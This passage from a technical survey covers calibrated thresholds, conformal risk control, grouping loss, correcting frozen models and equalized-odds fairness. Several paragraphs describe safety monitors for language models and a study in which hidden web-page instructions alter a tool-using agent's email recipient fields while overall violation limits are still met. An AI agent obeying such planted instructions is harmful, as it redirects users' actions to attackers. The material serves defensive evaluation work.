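*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned and calibrated thresholds on 39,935 public emails. The task was to flag phishing and spam while flagging at most 1% of legitimate emails, so the guarantee covered false alarms rather than misses. The scores came from BERT, a small language model trained for the task, and from two older general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, prompted for a probability. The tuned thresholds came from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the calibrated ones from a separate set of 2,000.

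| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, tuned | False alarms, calibrated | Recall, tuned | Recall, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.887 | 0.564 |

Sampling noise cannot explain why Claude's tuned threshold produced four times the permitted false alarms. On 1,705 emails, the standard error of the false alarm rate is only about a quarter of a percentage point. Bista and colleagues attribute the larger errors of the two general models to their coarse scores, which leave few thresholds to choose from. For both models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave the same false alarm rate and recall as the tuned threshold.

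GPT-4o's calibrated threshold is valid but misses 44% of the malicious emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject that scorer for this limit. Averaging three randomized replies per email gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 0.732, with 0.5% false alarms. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 0.800, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on chance.

The four-score screener would have a similar problem. Flagging bins A, B and C misses exactly 10% of harmful requests, so a sample of 200 contains 19 misses or fewer only 47% of the time. In the other 53% of cases, conformal risk control makes the operator flag all 800 requests, which meets the guarantee but no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

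Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated monitors that check a model's output during generation. Both the average and the high-probability methods kept false alarms within their limits on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The signal affected how many failures the monitors caught. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, a small open model, while monitors that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. The researchers also calibrated the miss rate, using only the unsafe examples, and found that a low miss rate came with many false alarms.

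### Subgroups and flagged cases

None of these bounds applies to an individual output, and a screener can meet an overall limit while failing on one group. If 10% of harmful requests are in one language, a screener can miss all the harmful requests in that language and still meet an overall limit of 10%, as long as it catches the rest.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in AI agents that call software tools. An agent that sends an email fills in fields such as the recipient and the body, and hidden instructions in a web page can change them. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, a 10% limit on overall violations let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, which determine where an action goes. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but every attack on a target field got through.

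The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of field, but each threshold needs its own examples. The strictest limit that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Target fields had enough, with between 145 and 531 calibration examples per model, but credentials, such as passwords, had at most 22. Rahman and colleagues pool the rarest kinds of field, which keeps the pool's average within the limit but can again hide a failure in one kind.

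Separate limits can also leave little utility. With a limit of 1% on target fields, violations stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models, but measured utility was 9.4% to 14.9%. These figures come from a diagnostic score computed using the attacker's text, which a deployed system would not have.

The denominator of a controlled rate matters too. *CORA* (2026) limits harmful actions by agents that operate mobile apps, and describes a setting of 0.01 as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But its formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system blocks, so the harmful share of the actions it carries out can be higher, as with Pham and colleagues' corrector. An operator who cares about the error rate among accepted cases has to control that rate directly. Learn then Test can do so, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question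 Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which gives a high-probability bound on the error rate among a language model's accepted answers.

### When the examples no longer match the traffic

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail after deployment. Bista and colleagues show that if the distribution of legitimate emails shifts by a total variation distance of ε, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than ε, the false alarm rate can rise from the target α to at most α + ε. With a 1% target, a shift of two percentage points can therefore triple the rate. In their tests, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails when it was calibrated on one source and applied to another. With the sources swapped, GPT-4o flagged 1.7%. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions.

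Drift can also make a rule too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling the costs of AI agents, calibrated its bounds on short conversations and applied them to long ones. The bounds covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly.

An update to the underlying model can do more damage. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied safety classifiers that use a language model's internal representations as input. The classifiers failed once those representations had drifted by about 1% to 2%, and their confidence scores were not useful for detecting the failures. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend a new calibration set after any change to the model or prompt.

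People also react to a threshold. Attackers learn which requests get through and send more of them, but the calibration examples were collected before the attackers adapted. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, recalibrate in rounds as the population responds, and prove that the risk stays controlled throughout. Their experiments are on credit default, where borrowers may respond to a lender's rule.

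An operator can break the guarantee by reusing the calibration data, even if traffic doesn't change. Under the 12-miss rule, a prompt with a true miss rate just over 10% has about a 3.2% chance of passing. If the operator tries 20 such prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 48%. The operator can prevent this by dividing the allowed error among the prompts or by testing the final choice on a fresh sample. For an operator who keeps adding examples and resetting the threshold, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a bound that holds for the whole sequence of thresholds at once, but it is more conservative early on.

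Weighting is one of three main responses to drift. It counts a calibration example more heavily if inputs like it have become more common. Under covariate shift, exact weights make the guarantee hold for the new population, but estimated weights don't ensure this. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reweights after an alarm signals drift. It describes this step as a heuristic with no guarantee and reports that the step often failed in its tests.

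Online updating makes the rule stricter after each error and slightly looser after each correct decision. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) proves that, for any sequence of scores, the average error over T decisions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T·γ)

where α₁ is the starting level and γ is the step size. With α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 decisions, but 9.1 points after 1,000. In *Green SARC*'s test, this kind of updating brought coverage back to 90.0%. The guarantee concerns only the long-run average, so a run of failures today can be offset by excessive caution next month. It also requires the operator to learn the correct answer after every decision, and a screener's operator rarely finds out about a harmful request that passed.

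Periodic recalibration restores the original guarantee for traffic that resembles the new sample. That sample must include requests the screener passed, because reviewers who see only flagged requests can't find the harmful requests it missed. Each recalibration needs about 800 random labels to get about 200 harmful examples when a quarter of requests are harmful, but about 20,000 when only 1% are.

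## Which errors can no correction remove?

An operator can use more labels to learn how often requests with a given score are harmful, but not to separate requests that share a score. In the original screener, bin C contains 40 harmful requests and 160 harmless ones, all with a score of 0.2. Suppose anyone who read these requests could tell which were harmful.

Now suppose a customer demands a recall of at least 0.90 and a precision of at least 0.60. Among rules that use only the score and reach that recall, the most precise one flags bins A, B and C, and its precision is only 0.45, so no rule based on the score alone can meet both requirements. At a precision of 0.60, the highest possible recall is 0.75, reached by flagging A, B and a random quarter of C. Randomizing can't improve on this, because on average four fifths of the requests flagged in C are harmless, whatever share of the bin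 the rule flags. An algorithm that adjusts penalty weights would keep raising them without ever finding a rule that meets both requirements.

A model that could tell the harmful requests in C from the harmless ones could flag A, B and only the 40 harmful requests in C. It would catch 180 harmful requests with 60 false alarms, for a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.75. A better model could therefore meet the requirement, but no correction that uses only this score can.

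### Three sources of error

The squared error of a score, or Brier score, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. In a bin with a calibrated score p, it is p(1 − p).

| Bin | Share of requests | Squared error in the bin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| B | 1/8 | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| C | 1/4 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
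| D | 1/2 | 0.048 | 0.024 |

The total is 0.106. A model that could separate the requests in bin C would give them scores of 1 and 0 and make no error there, so merging them adds 0.040 to the total. The other 0.066 comes from bins A, B and D. If nothing in the text of those requests distinguishes the harmful from the harmless, no model that takes only the text as input can reduce that part.

Miscalibration adds a third part. If the screener reports 0.3 for bin B instead of 0.5, the squared error rises by 1/8 × 0.2² = 0.005, to 0.111. Let S be the reported score, R the observed frequency of harm at that score, Q the true probability of harm given the whole input, and Y the outcome. Then

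E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − R)²] + E[(R − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

and for the screener, 0.111 = 0.005 + 0.040 + 0.066.

The first term is miscalibration, which a correction can remove by replacing S with R. The second is grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score. Only information finer than the score can reduce it. The third is ambiguity in the input, which no method that uses only this input can remove.

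Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the same split for every proper loss, meaning a loss whose average is lowest when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. For log loss, the grouping term equals the information about the label that is in the input but not in the score. Recalibration cannot reduce this term, because a function of the score gives the same output to all inputs that share a score. It can increase the term by merging different scores, as the flat steps of isotonic regression do.

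Whether an input is ambiguous depends on what it includes. A locksmith and a burglar can send the same question about opening a lock. A screener that reads only the text cannot tell them apart, but one that also sees the account's history might. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore split the third term again, into a part that a fuller description of the situation would resolve and a part that would remain.

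Calibration tests do not detect grouping loss. If half of all inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, a model that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a grouping loss of 0.16. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

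### How to measure grouping loss

Measuring miscalibration requires only labels and scores. Grouping loss is harder to measure because it depends on Q, and each input usually has a single yes-or-no label, which is not enough to determine its probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They sort labeled examples into bins by score and use half of the examples to fit a decision tree in each bin. The tree splits the network's penultimate layer, the representation just before the output, into regions chosen so that the frequency of positive cases differs between them. They then measure the frequency in each region on the other half of the examples. If the examples with a score of 0.7 split into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01.

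The raw estimate is too high for two reasons. Observed frequencies in small regions differ by chance even when the true frequencies are equal, and each bin merges slightly different scores, which adds variation between cases that the model's own scores already distinguish. The method subtracts an estimate of both effects. It cannot detect differences within a region, so the corrected estimate can still be far below the true grouping loss.

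The researchers tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most of the models had substantial grouping loss, and it remained after isotonic regression. One recalibrated model, ConvNeXt, was strongly overconfident in one part of its representation space and underconfident in another. BART, a language model, showed the same pattern when sorting questions by topic. It had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but showed no sign of it on the five topics it had been trained on. A score that works well on familiar inputs can therefore give the same value to very different cases when the inputs are unfamiliar.

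A chatbot's confidence score covers an especially wide range of tasks. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a score that is too low for questions about US state capitals and too high for citations of theorems in functional analysis, but perfectly calibrated when the two are combined.

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) measured this with questions about birth dates, company founders and composers. The researchers scored each answer by its agreement with the same model's other answers to that question. For Mistral-7B on birth dates, the scores looked well calibrated overall and for Americans and French people, but were badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The researchers compared ordinary isotonic regression with a version that fits a separate curve to each of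 eight groups. A decision tree finds these groups from the model's representation of the question. The table gives the estimated grouping loss.

| Model and questions | Original score | One curve | One curve per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, composers | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.009 |
| LLaMA-13B, birth dates | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B, composers | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B, birth dates | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

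Remapping all scores with a single curve cannot reduce the true grouping loss, so the drop in the last row must come from the estimate, which is only a lower bound on that loss. The group-specific curves could reduce the true loss because they used the representation as well as the score. Access to the representation required open models, and the method had no advantage on open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue.

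### When does grouping loss change a decision?

Only some grouping loss harms an operator. Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 3 and a false alarm a penalty of 1, so the threshold for flagging is 0.25. If bin A mixes requests with probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0, the screener should flag them all anyway. Bin C has a score of 0.2, so the screener passes every request in it, at an average penalty of 0.6 per request. Someone who could separate the two kinds of request in that bin would incur no penalty.

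Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, bound this avoidable cost without knowing the individual probabilities. Let p be the calibrated score, t the threshold, V the variance of the true probabilities at that score, and a and b the costs of a miss and a false alarm. For a score below the threshold, the avoidable cost per request is at least

(a + b)·max(0, V − p(t − p))

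and at most

½(a + b)·(√(V + (p − t)²) − |p − t|)

The variance can be at most p(t − p) without making any decision wrong, and it reaches this limit when every true probability is either 0 or t. For bin C, V is 0.16 and p(t − p) is 0.01, so the bounds are 0.60 and 0.71, and the true value is 0.60. When the score equals the threshold, p(t − p) is zero, so any grouping loss makes some decisions wrong.

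The researchers used these bounds to predict which models would benefit from more than recalibration. They tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets at 11 thresholds. An estimate of the loss from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in the benefit of isotonic regression. The midpoint of the two grouping bounds explained about half of the variation in the further benefit of more powerful methods. Standard measures such as accuracy-style rankings and calibration error explained at most 10% of that variation.

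More elaborate recalibration methods did not beat isotonic regression, which was at least ten times faster. The methods that did beat it, such as retraining the last layer or fitting decision trees to the model's representation and output, all used information beyond the score. Boosted trees, the slowest of these, took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. A faster method, which recalibrates separately in each region that the grouping-loss estimator finds, brought a smaller improvement. An operator can therefore estimate the grouping loss first and use a stronger method only where the estimate is high.

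### The Bayes gap

Pham and colleagues state the limit for a corrector with any kind of information. Let X be everything the corrector may read, m(X) the frozen model's predicted probabilities, and π(X) the true probabilities given X. The Bayes gap is

d(X) = m(X) − π(X)

The theorem covers cross-entropy, squared error and similar convex losses. For these losses, a correction based on X can remove only the excess loss that comes from this gap. If the gap is zero, no such correction lowers the expected loss.

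The proof uses the slope of the expected loss with respect to the model's raw outputs, which the corrector adjusts. At a corrected prediction p, this slope is p − π(X), because the unknown label enters it only through its average, π(X). Since the loss is convex, it is lowest where the slope is zero, at p = π(X). Pham and colleagues note that the underlying geometry is classical. Their contribution is to point out that a frozen model can have a large error that correction can do little to reduce. For example, a forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin has a large squared error but no Bayes gap.

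If the corrector reads only some function U of the input, it can at best reach π_U, the true probabilities given U. For squared error,

E‖p − π(X)‖² = E‖p − π_U‖² + E‖π_U − π(X)‖²

and no choice of p based on U changes the second term. When U is the score, the two terms are miscalibration and grouping loss. The limit also applies to methods that edit a model's internal representation, because a corrector with the same information could produce the same final output directly.

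To separate the gap from the total error, Pham and colleagues built an artificial classification task with known true probabilities. One setting controlled how ambiguous the inputs were, and another how biased the model was. In each of 12 configurations, they chose the bias so that accuracy before correction stayed near 0.65. The average squared Bayes gap ranged from 0.369 down to 0.0005. Over ten random repetitions, the accuracy gained by correction had a correlation of 0.99 with this gap. The most biased configuration gained 11 percentage points, while the one whose error was almost entirely ambiguity gained nothing. The theorem concerns expected loss, not accuracy, so this correlation is an experimental finding.

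### Correcting nine frozen models

Pham and colleagues' method, GUARD, is for models that lose part of their input after deployment, such as a heart-monitoring model trained on twelve electrical leads that now receives two. For each new case, GUARD finds labeled examples with similar internal representations, averages their labels to estimate π(X), and blends this estimate with the frozen prediction. A simpler model then uses five features to estimate how likely the blend is to beat the original prediction. GUARD uses the blend only when that likelihood is above a threshold set by conformal risk control.

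The researchers applied GUARD to nine pairs of frozen models and datasets, with 44 kinds of missing or damaged input. They counted a correction as harmful if it raised the loss on a case by more than 0.05, and set a budget of 0.2 for the share of all cases that receive a harmful correction. The table compares GUARD with the same correction applied to every case, and groups three drug-binding datasets together.

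| Task | Accuracy gain, all corrected | Accuracy gain, GUARD | Harm, all corrected | Harm, GUARD | Harmful share of GUARD's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video | 0.067 | 0.051 | 0.331 | 0.106 | 32% |
| Emotion in conversation | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.315 | 0.086 | 29% |
| Activity from body sensors | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.169 | 26% |
| Events in sound and video | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.300 | 0.178 | 29% |
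| Hand movements from muscle signals | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.125 | 0.072 | 17% |
| Heart recordings | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.150 | 19% |
| Drug binding | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.275 | 0.150 | 24% |

Correcting everything exceeded the harm budget on six of the seven tasks. GUARD stayed within the budget on all of them and kept most of the gain.

The results for individual conditions also show that a model's total error differs from the error a correction can remove. With eight of the sixteen muscle electrodes working, GUARD raised accuracy from 0.664 to 0.767. With two working, the frozen model's accuracy was lower, at 0.623, but GUARD raised it only to 0.643, probably because two electrodes carry too little information to distinguish the movements. On heart recordings, GUARD helped more when more leads were missing. It made almost no difference with one lead missing, but with only two leads left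 it raised the AUC, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.578 to 0.826. Those two leads still held much of the information that the model was failing to use. The true gap is unknown on real data, so these explanations are less certain than the conclusions from the artificial experiment.

### Why good corrections still do harm

Between 17% and 32% of the corrections that GUARD applied were harmful, but they may still have been right to make, because even the best possible correction can increase the loss on an individual prediction. Suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. The best possible correction changes the prediction to 0.7. This raises the log loss by 0.25 in the 70% of cases where the outcome occurs and lowers it by 1.10 in the other 30%, so the average loss falls by 0.15.

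Pham and colleagues prove a lower limit on the share of harmful corrections in two-class problems. Among corrections large enough to exceed the tolerance for one of the two labels, that share is at least the error rate of the best possible classifier on those cases. A better gate cannot remove this harm, because it comes from ambiguity in the input. On every task, GUARD still reduced average loss on the cases it corrected. It also turned wrong decisions into right ones more often than the reverse, by a factor of 1.4 for emotions and 8 for hand movements.

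A correction is also suited only to the information available when it was fitted. When the researchers fitted GUARD to hand-movement data from few electrodes and reused it with many, the harm rate reached 0.52 and accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points. Reuse also exceeded the budget for sentiment and emotion, with harm rates of 0.23 and 0.22. The true probabilities given two electrodes differ from those given fourteen, so a correction fitted to the first can worsen a good prediction based on the second. In this application, the system can detect which inputs are missing and switch to a correction fitted for that condition.

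Building the correction requires labels or a substitute. Two populations can have the same inputs and model outputs but different labels, so no method can find the Bayes gap from unlabeled data alone. In the retrieval step, predictions made from fuller input can replace labels if they are accurate enough. This substitution changed the gain by at most 0.003 when the predictions' accuracy was at least 0.83, but removed most of the gain when accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.61. GUARD still needs labels to fit its gate and set the threshold. On heart recordings, where the retrieval examples already had labels, 40 new labels preserved 78% of the gain.

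### When the corrector becomes a second model

A corrector with more access to the model can remove some grouping loss. Suppose a corrector can tell from the screener's internal representation that 100 of the 160 harmless requests in bin C are harmless, but cannot distinguish the other 60 from the 40 harmful ones. The table shows the best possible results at each level of access.

| What the corrector receives | Squared error | Precision at a recall of 0.90 |
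|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Labels ("flag" or "pass") | 0.120 | 0.30 |
| Scores | 0.106 | 0.45 |
| Representation | 0.096 | 0.60 |
| Full text of the request | 0.066 | 0.75 |

With access to the representation, a corrector can meet the customer's demand for a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60. Real models often retain such unused distinctions. *Beyond Calibration* used decision trees to find groups with different error rates in the penultimate layer, which showed that the network had computed information that its final score left out. A new readout, a small model trained on the representation, can use this information. But if the network discarded a distinction before that layer, the corrector needs the input itself.

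When the corrector can see the input, the best prediction is π(X), which does not depend on the frozen model. The frozen score is a function of X, so a sufficiently good corrector could work out from X anything the score provides. In practice, the score is still useful because the corrector then doesn't have to learn the whole task. But the more the corrector relies on its own reading of X, the less the system depends on the frozen model. GUARD already shifts toward its own estimate when the spoken words are missing. On the sentiment task, that estimate received an average weight of 0.70 in the blend without the spoken words, compared with 0.12 with them.

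The frozen model's score can also determine which cases the second model reads. For the screener, the second model could read only the 200 requests in bin C, while the score alone determines the result for the other 600. If the second model catches 36 of the 40 harmful requests and wrongly flags 16 of the 160 harmless ones, the combined system has a precision of 0.70 but a recall of only 0.88. The second model's errors put recall below the customer's floor, although the text contains enough information to meet it. The operator has to test the second model as thoroughly as any other classifier, which removes much of the saving that made a small correction attractive.

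## Does correcting afterwards lose to training with the constraint?

A frozen model's score can lack information that a constraint requires. A developer who can still train the model may be able to preserve that information by imposing the constraint during training. Researchers have compared this approach with post-hoc correction most thoroughly for equalized odds, a fairness constraint.

### Equalized odds

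Equalized odds requires a model's true positive rate and false positive rate to each be the same across groups. If a lender uses the model to approve loans, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and the same must hold for people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match.

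Both criteria allow a perfectly accurate model, whereas demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, rules one out if the groups repay at different rates. A lender could also satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another.

To enforce equalized odds on a frozen model, Hardt and colleagues use a rule that receives only the model's output and the applicant's group. Suppose the model returns only "approve" or "reject". In group 1 it approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. In group 0 these rates are 70% and 10%. For group 1, the corrected rule keeps each approval with probability 0.775 and approves each rejected applicant with probability 0.025. Group 1's rates then match group 0's. If half of all applicants would repay and both kinds of error have the same penalty, no other correction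 of these outputs that satisfies equalized odds makes fewer errors.

This correction makes the model worse for group 1 without improving it for group 0. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender's results now depend on the group for which the model works worst, so the lender has a reason to collect better data about that group.

A model that returns scores gives the corrector more options. The corrector finds the best pair of rates that every group can reach, then achieves it by randomizing between at most two thresholds per group, as for a recall floor. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy, and one fixed threshold per group is enough if the scores vary continuously.

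### When the correction loses nothing

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment, given the whole application and the applicant's group, then the best fair rule needs only the score and the group. In that case, training with the constraint cannot beat correcting afterwards.

The proof takes any fair rule that uses the whole application and turns it into one that depends only on the score and the group. The new rule replaces each applicant's application with that of a randomly chosen person with the same score and group, then applies the original rule to the replacement. The error rates in each group stay the same because the score is already the true probability of repayment, so among people with the same score and group, the rest of the application doesn't help predict who will repay.

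Real scores are only approximately right. Let d be the largest gap, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, between the share of people whose score is above the threshold and the share whose true probability is above it. Then

error of the best corrected rule ≤ lowest error of any fair rule + 2√2·d

If d is 0.02, correcting afterwards loses at most 5.7 percentage points. The true probability is the score with the lowest expected squared error, so researchers often describe the condition as near-optimal squared error. The bound resembles the one Xian and colleagues proved for demographic parity.

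### When the model keeps only its decisions

A year later, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* how badly the correction can fail. In one version of their example, half of applicants repay. Group membership A matches the outcome 90% of the time, and a feature X, say a clean payment record, matches it 80%. Among applicants with the same outcome, A and X are independent. The table shows 1,000 applicants.

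| Group A | Feature X | Applicants | Would repay | True probability | Most accurate decision | Fair decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 370 | 360 | 0.97 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 130 | 90 | 0.69 | approve | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 130 | 40 | 0.31 | reject | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 10 | 0.03 | reject | reject |

A model trained only for accuracy approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It makes 100 errors, the fewest possible, but its output is a copy of the group label A. A corrector given this output and the group cannot distinguish applicants within a group. To equalize the rates, it has to approve everyone with the same probability, which makes it wrong half the time.

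Predicting X is fair, because in both groups it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Its error rate is 20%, so a developer who trains with the constraint can reach that rate, while someone who corrects the finished model's decisions cannot get below 50%.

The outcome changes if the model keeps its probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, the lender approves exactly the applicants with a clean payment record, and the error rate is again 20%. No fair rule does better, by the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. Rounding 0.97 and 0.69 to the same decision discarded the information needed for this correction. An operator who may later have to meet a new constraint should therefore store scores as well as decisions.

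Storing the raw output does not help with every model. Support vector machines train with the hinge loss, which does not reward accurate probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues show that the best model under this loss also outputs a copy of A. They note that the guarantee extends to any strictly convex loss, as long as training can pick any function and finds the best one.

In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) prove the more general result that correcting stored decisions is equivalent to training with the fairness constraint and one extra restriction. The final rule must treat people alike if they share a group and an original decision. An extra restriction cannot improve the best achievable result, so correcting stored decisions is at best as good as training with the constraint. Tang and Zhang add that this does not contradict the earlier theorem, because a score contains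 more information about the outcome than a decision.

### When the model never used the feature

In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, even the score is useless. Suppose the developer, for simplicity, allows the model to use only one feature. A is the best single predictor of repayment, so training to minimize squared error gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1.

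| Model | Squared error | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-feature model, using A | 0.09 | no |
| Best fair correction of that model | 0.25 | yes |
| One-feature model using X | 0.16 | yes |

The corrected model gives everyone a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A developer who imposed the constraint during training would have chosen X instead. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the same can happen when a model may use both features but has a limit on the total size of its weights. Developers often impose such limits to prevent overfitting.

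The score in this example is perfectly calibrated within each group, since 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repay. But it has grouping loss, because in group 1 it gives the same 0.9 to people whose true probabilities are 0.97 and 0.69. The best fair rule that can be derived from this score is therefore a coin toss.

### Eleven thousand models

These examples are artificial, and *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* does not show how often real models resemble them. Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models to find out in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Their five main datasets come from a US census survey and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. The datasets concern income, commuting time, health insurance, changes of address and employment, and the groups are defined by race. The researchers compared 20 setups, of which 16 combined a standard model with a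 fairness method and four used a standard model alone. They trained 50 versions of each setup on every dataset, with randomly chosen settings.

Earlier comparisons had two flaws. A new fairness method often came with a stronger underlying model, so its good results could have come from that model rather than from how the method imposed the constraint. The new method also usually met the constraint only approximately, while the correction met it exactly and took the full loss in accuracy.

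Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a step they call unprocessing. It takes a model trained with a fairness constraint and sets each group's threshold to give the highest accuracy, ignoring the constraint. This shows how good the model's scores are. They then took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set its thresholds again, this time allowing the groups' error rates to differ by at most a fixed amount. They repeated this for many such limits, which solved the second problem because they could compare every method with an equally strict correction.

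On every dataset, thresholds on that single model matched or beat all the other models at every level of strictness, within 95% confidence intervals. The researchers got the same result when they used only the two largest racial groups, and again on a separate medical survey.

Fairness methods still contributed to this result, because on three of the five census datasets the most accurate model was one trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the method produced more accurate scores in these cases. They suggest that extra computing time may be one reason, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the standard model.

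The study offers limited reassurance to the operator of a frozen model, because its thresholds won when applied to the best of 1,000 models and the operator has only one. On the two datasets detailed in the main text, no model based on logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. An operator with a frozen logistic regression might therefore do better with a new model, trained with or without the constraint.

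Exact equality may require random decisions for all but one group, but a small tolerance can also reduce that need. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, allowing the rates to differ by 0.05 removed it.

All of this evidence comes from tables of facts about people. In *Where to Intervene?*, a 2026 benchmark that also uses tabular data, correcting outputs afterwards reduced the differences between groups more than changing the data or the training did. Its models trained on synthetic records, which a program generates with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Results depended on the correction method, and a variant that also tries to preserve calibration was the least consistent.

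Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future work. Xian and colleagues tested their correction on text, using a logistic regression that predicts people's occupations from BERT representations of their biographies. Their method brought the groups' prediction rates closer together than a rival correction did, but some difference remained, probably because of limited data. They did not compare it with training under the constraint, so the experiment cannot show which approach is better for text.

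### Why the theorems and the experiments differ

Correcting afterwards loses nothing when, within each group, the score separates the people whom the best fair rule treats differently. Hardt and colleagues assume such a score. Woodworth and colleagues give examples that break this condition, first by rounding the score and then by leaving a feature out of the model. Cruz and Hardt think their data nearly met the condition, because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably produce scores near the true probabilities on tabular data.

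The probabilities don't have to be right to meet the condition, because only their order within each group matters. If the lender's model reported 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 0.97, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.03, two thresholds would still recover the fair rule. An operator can estimate the grouping loss separately in each group, and a large value suggests that a model trained with the constraint might do much better. Grouping loss tends to be larger on inputs unlike the training data, so a correction may lose more on those inputs.

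When Tang and Zhang tested several methods with logistic regression, the correction violated equalized odds the least but did not have the lowest error. Because the methods reached different levels of fairness, the comparison does not show which would be most accurate at the same level.

### Using both

A developer who can train the model can combine the two methods. Woodworth and colleagues propose training on half of the data with an approximate constraint, then correcting the result with the other half.

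Correcting afterwards is useful because a flexible model trained with the constraint can satisfy it on the training data but violate it on new people. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this violation can grow with the complexity of the set of models searched in training. Correcting a yes-or-no decision for two groups requires fitting only four probabilities, so it can overfit far less.

Training with the constraint is useful because it limits how much the correction can raise the error. If a model's error rates differ between groups by at most α, making them exactly equal raises the error by at most α. With a difference of 0.03, the error rises by no more than three percentage points. In the lending example, the accurate model's rates differ by 1, the largest possible difference, so the limit allows any increase in error.

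Neither step removes the need for labels from every combination of group and outcome. To tell a fair rule from one whose rates differ by α or more, with a chance of error δ, Woodworth and colleagues show that it is enough to have

n > 16·log(32/δ) / (α²·P)

examples, where P is the share of people in the rarest combination. In the lending example, only 5% of applicants belong to group 0 and would repay. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 207,000 examples. The bound is cautious, and fewer would often do, but it shows how quickly the requirement grows when one combination is rare.

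Training with the exact constraint can also take too much computing time. Woodworth and colleagues therefore propose a weaker constraint that applies only to the correlations between the prediction, the group and the outcome. They prove that, for linear models and squared error, one can calculate the best constrained model directly from the best unconstrained one, so correcting afterwards does as well as training with this weaker constraint.

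### Rules about which answers are possible

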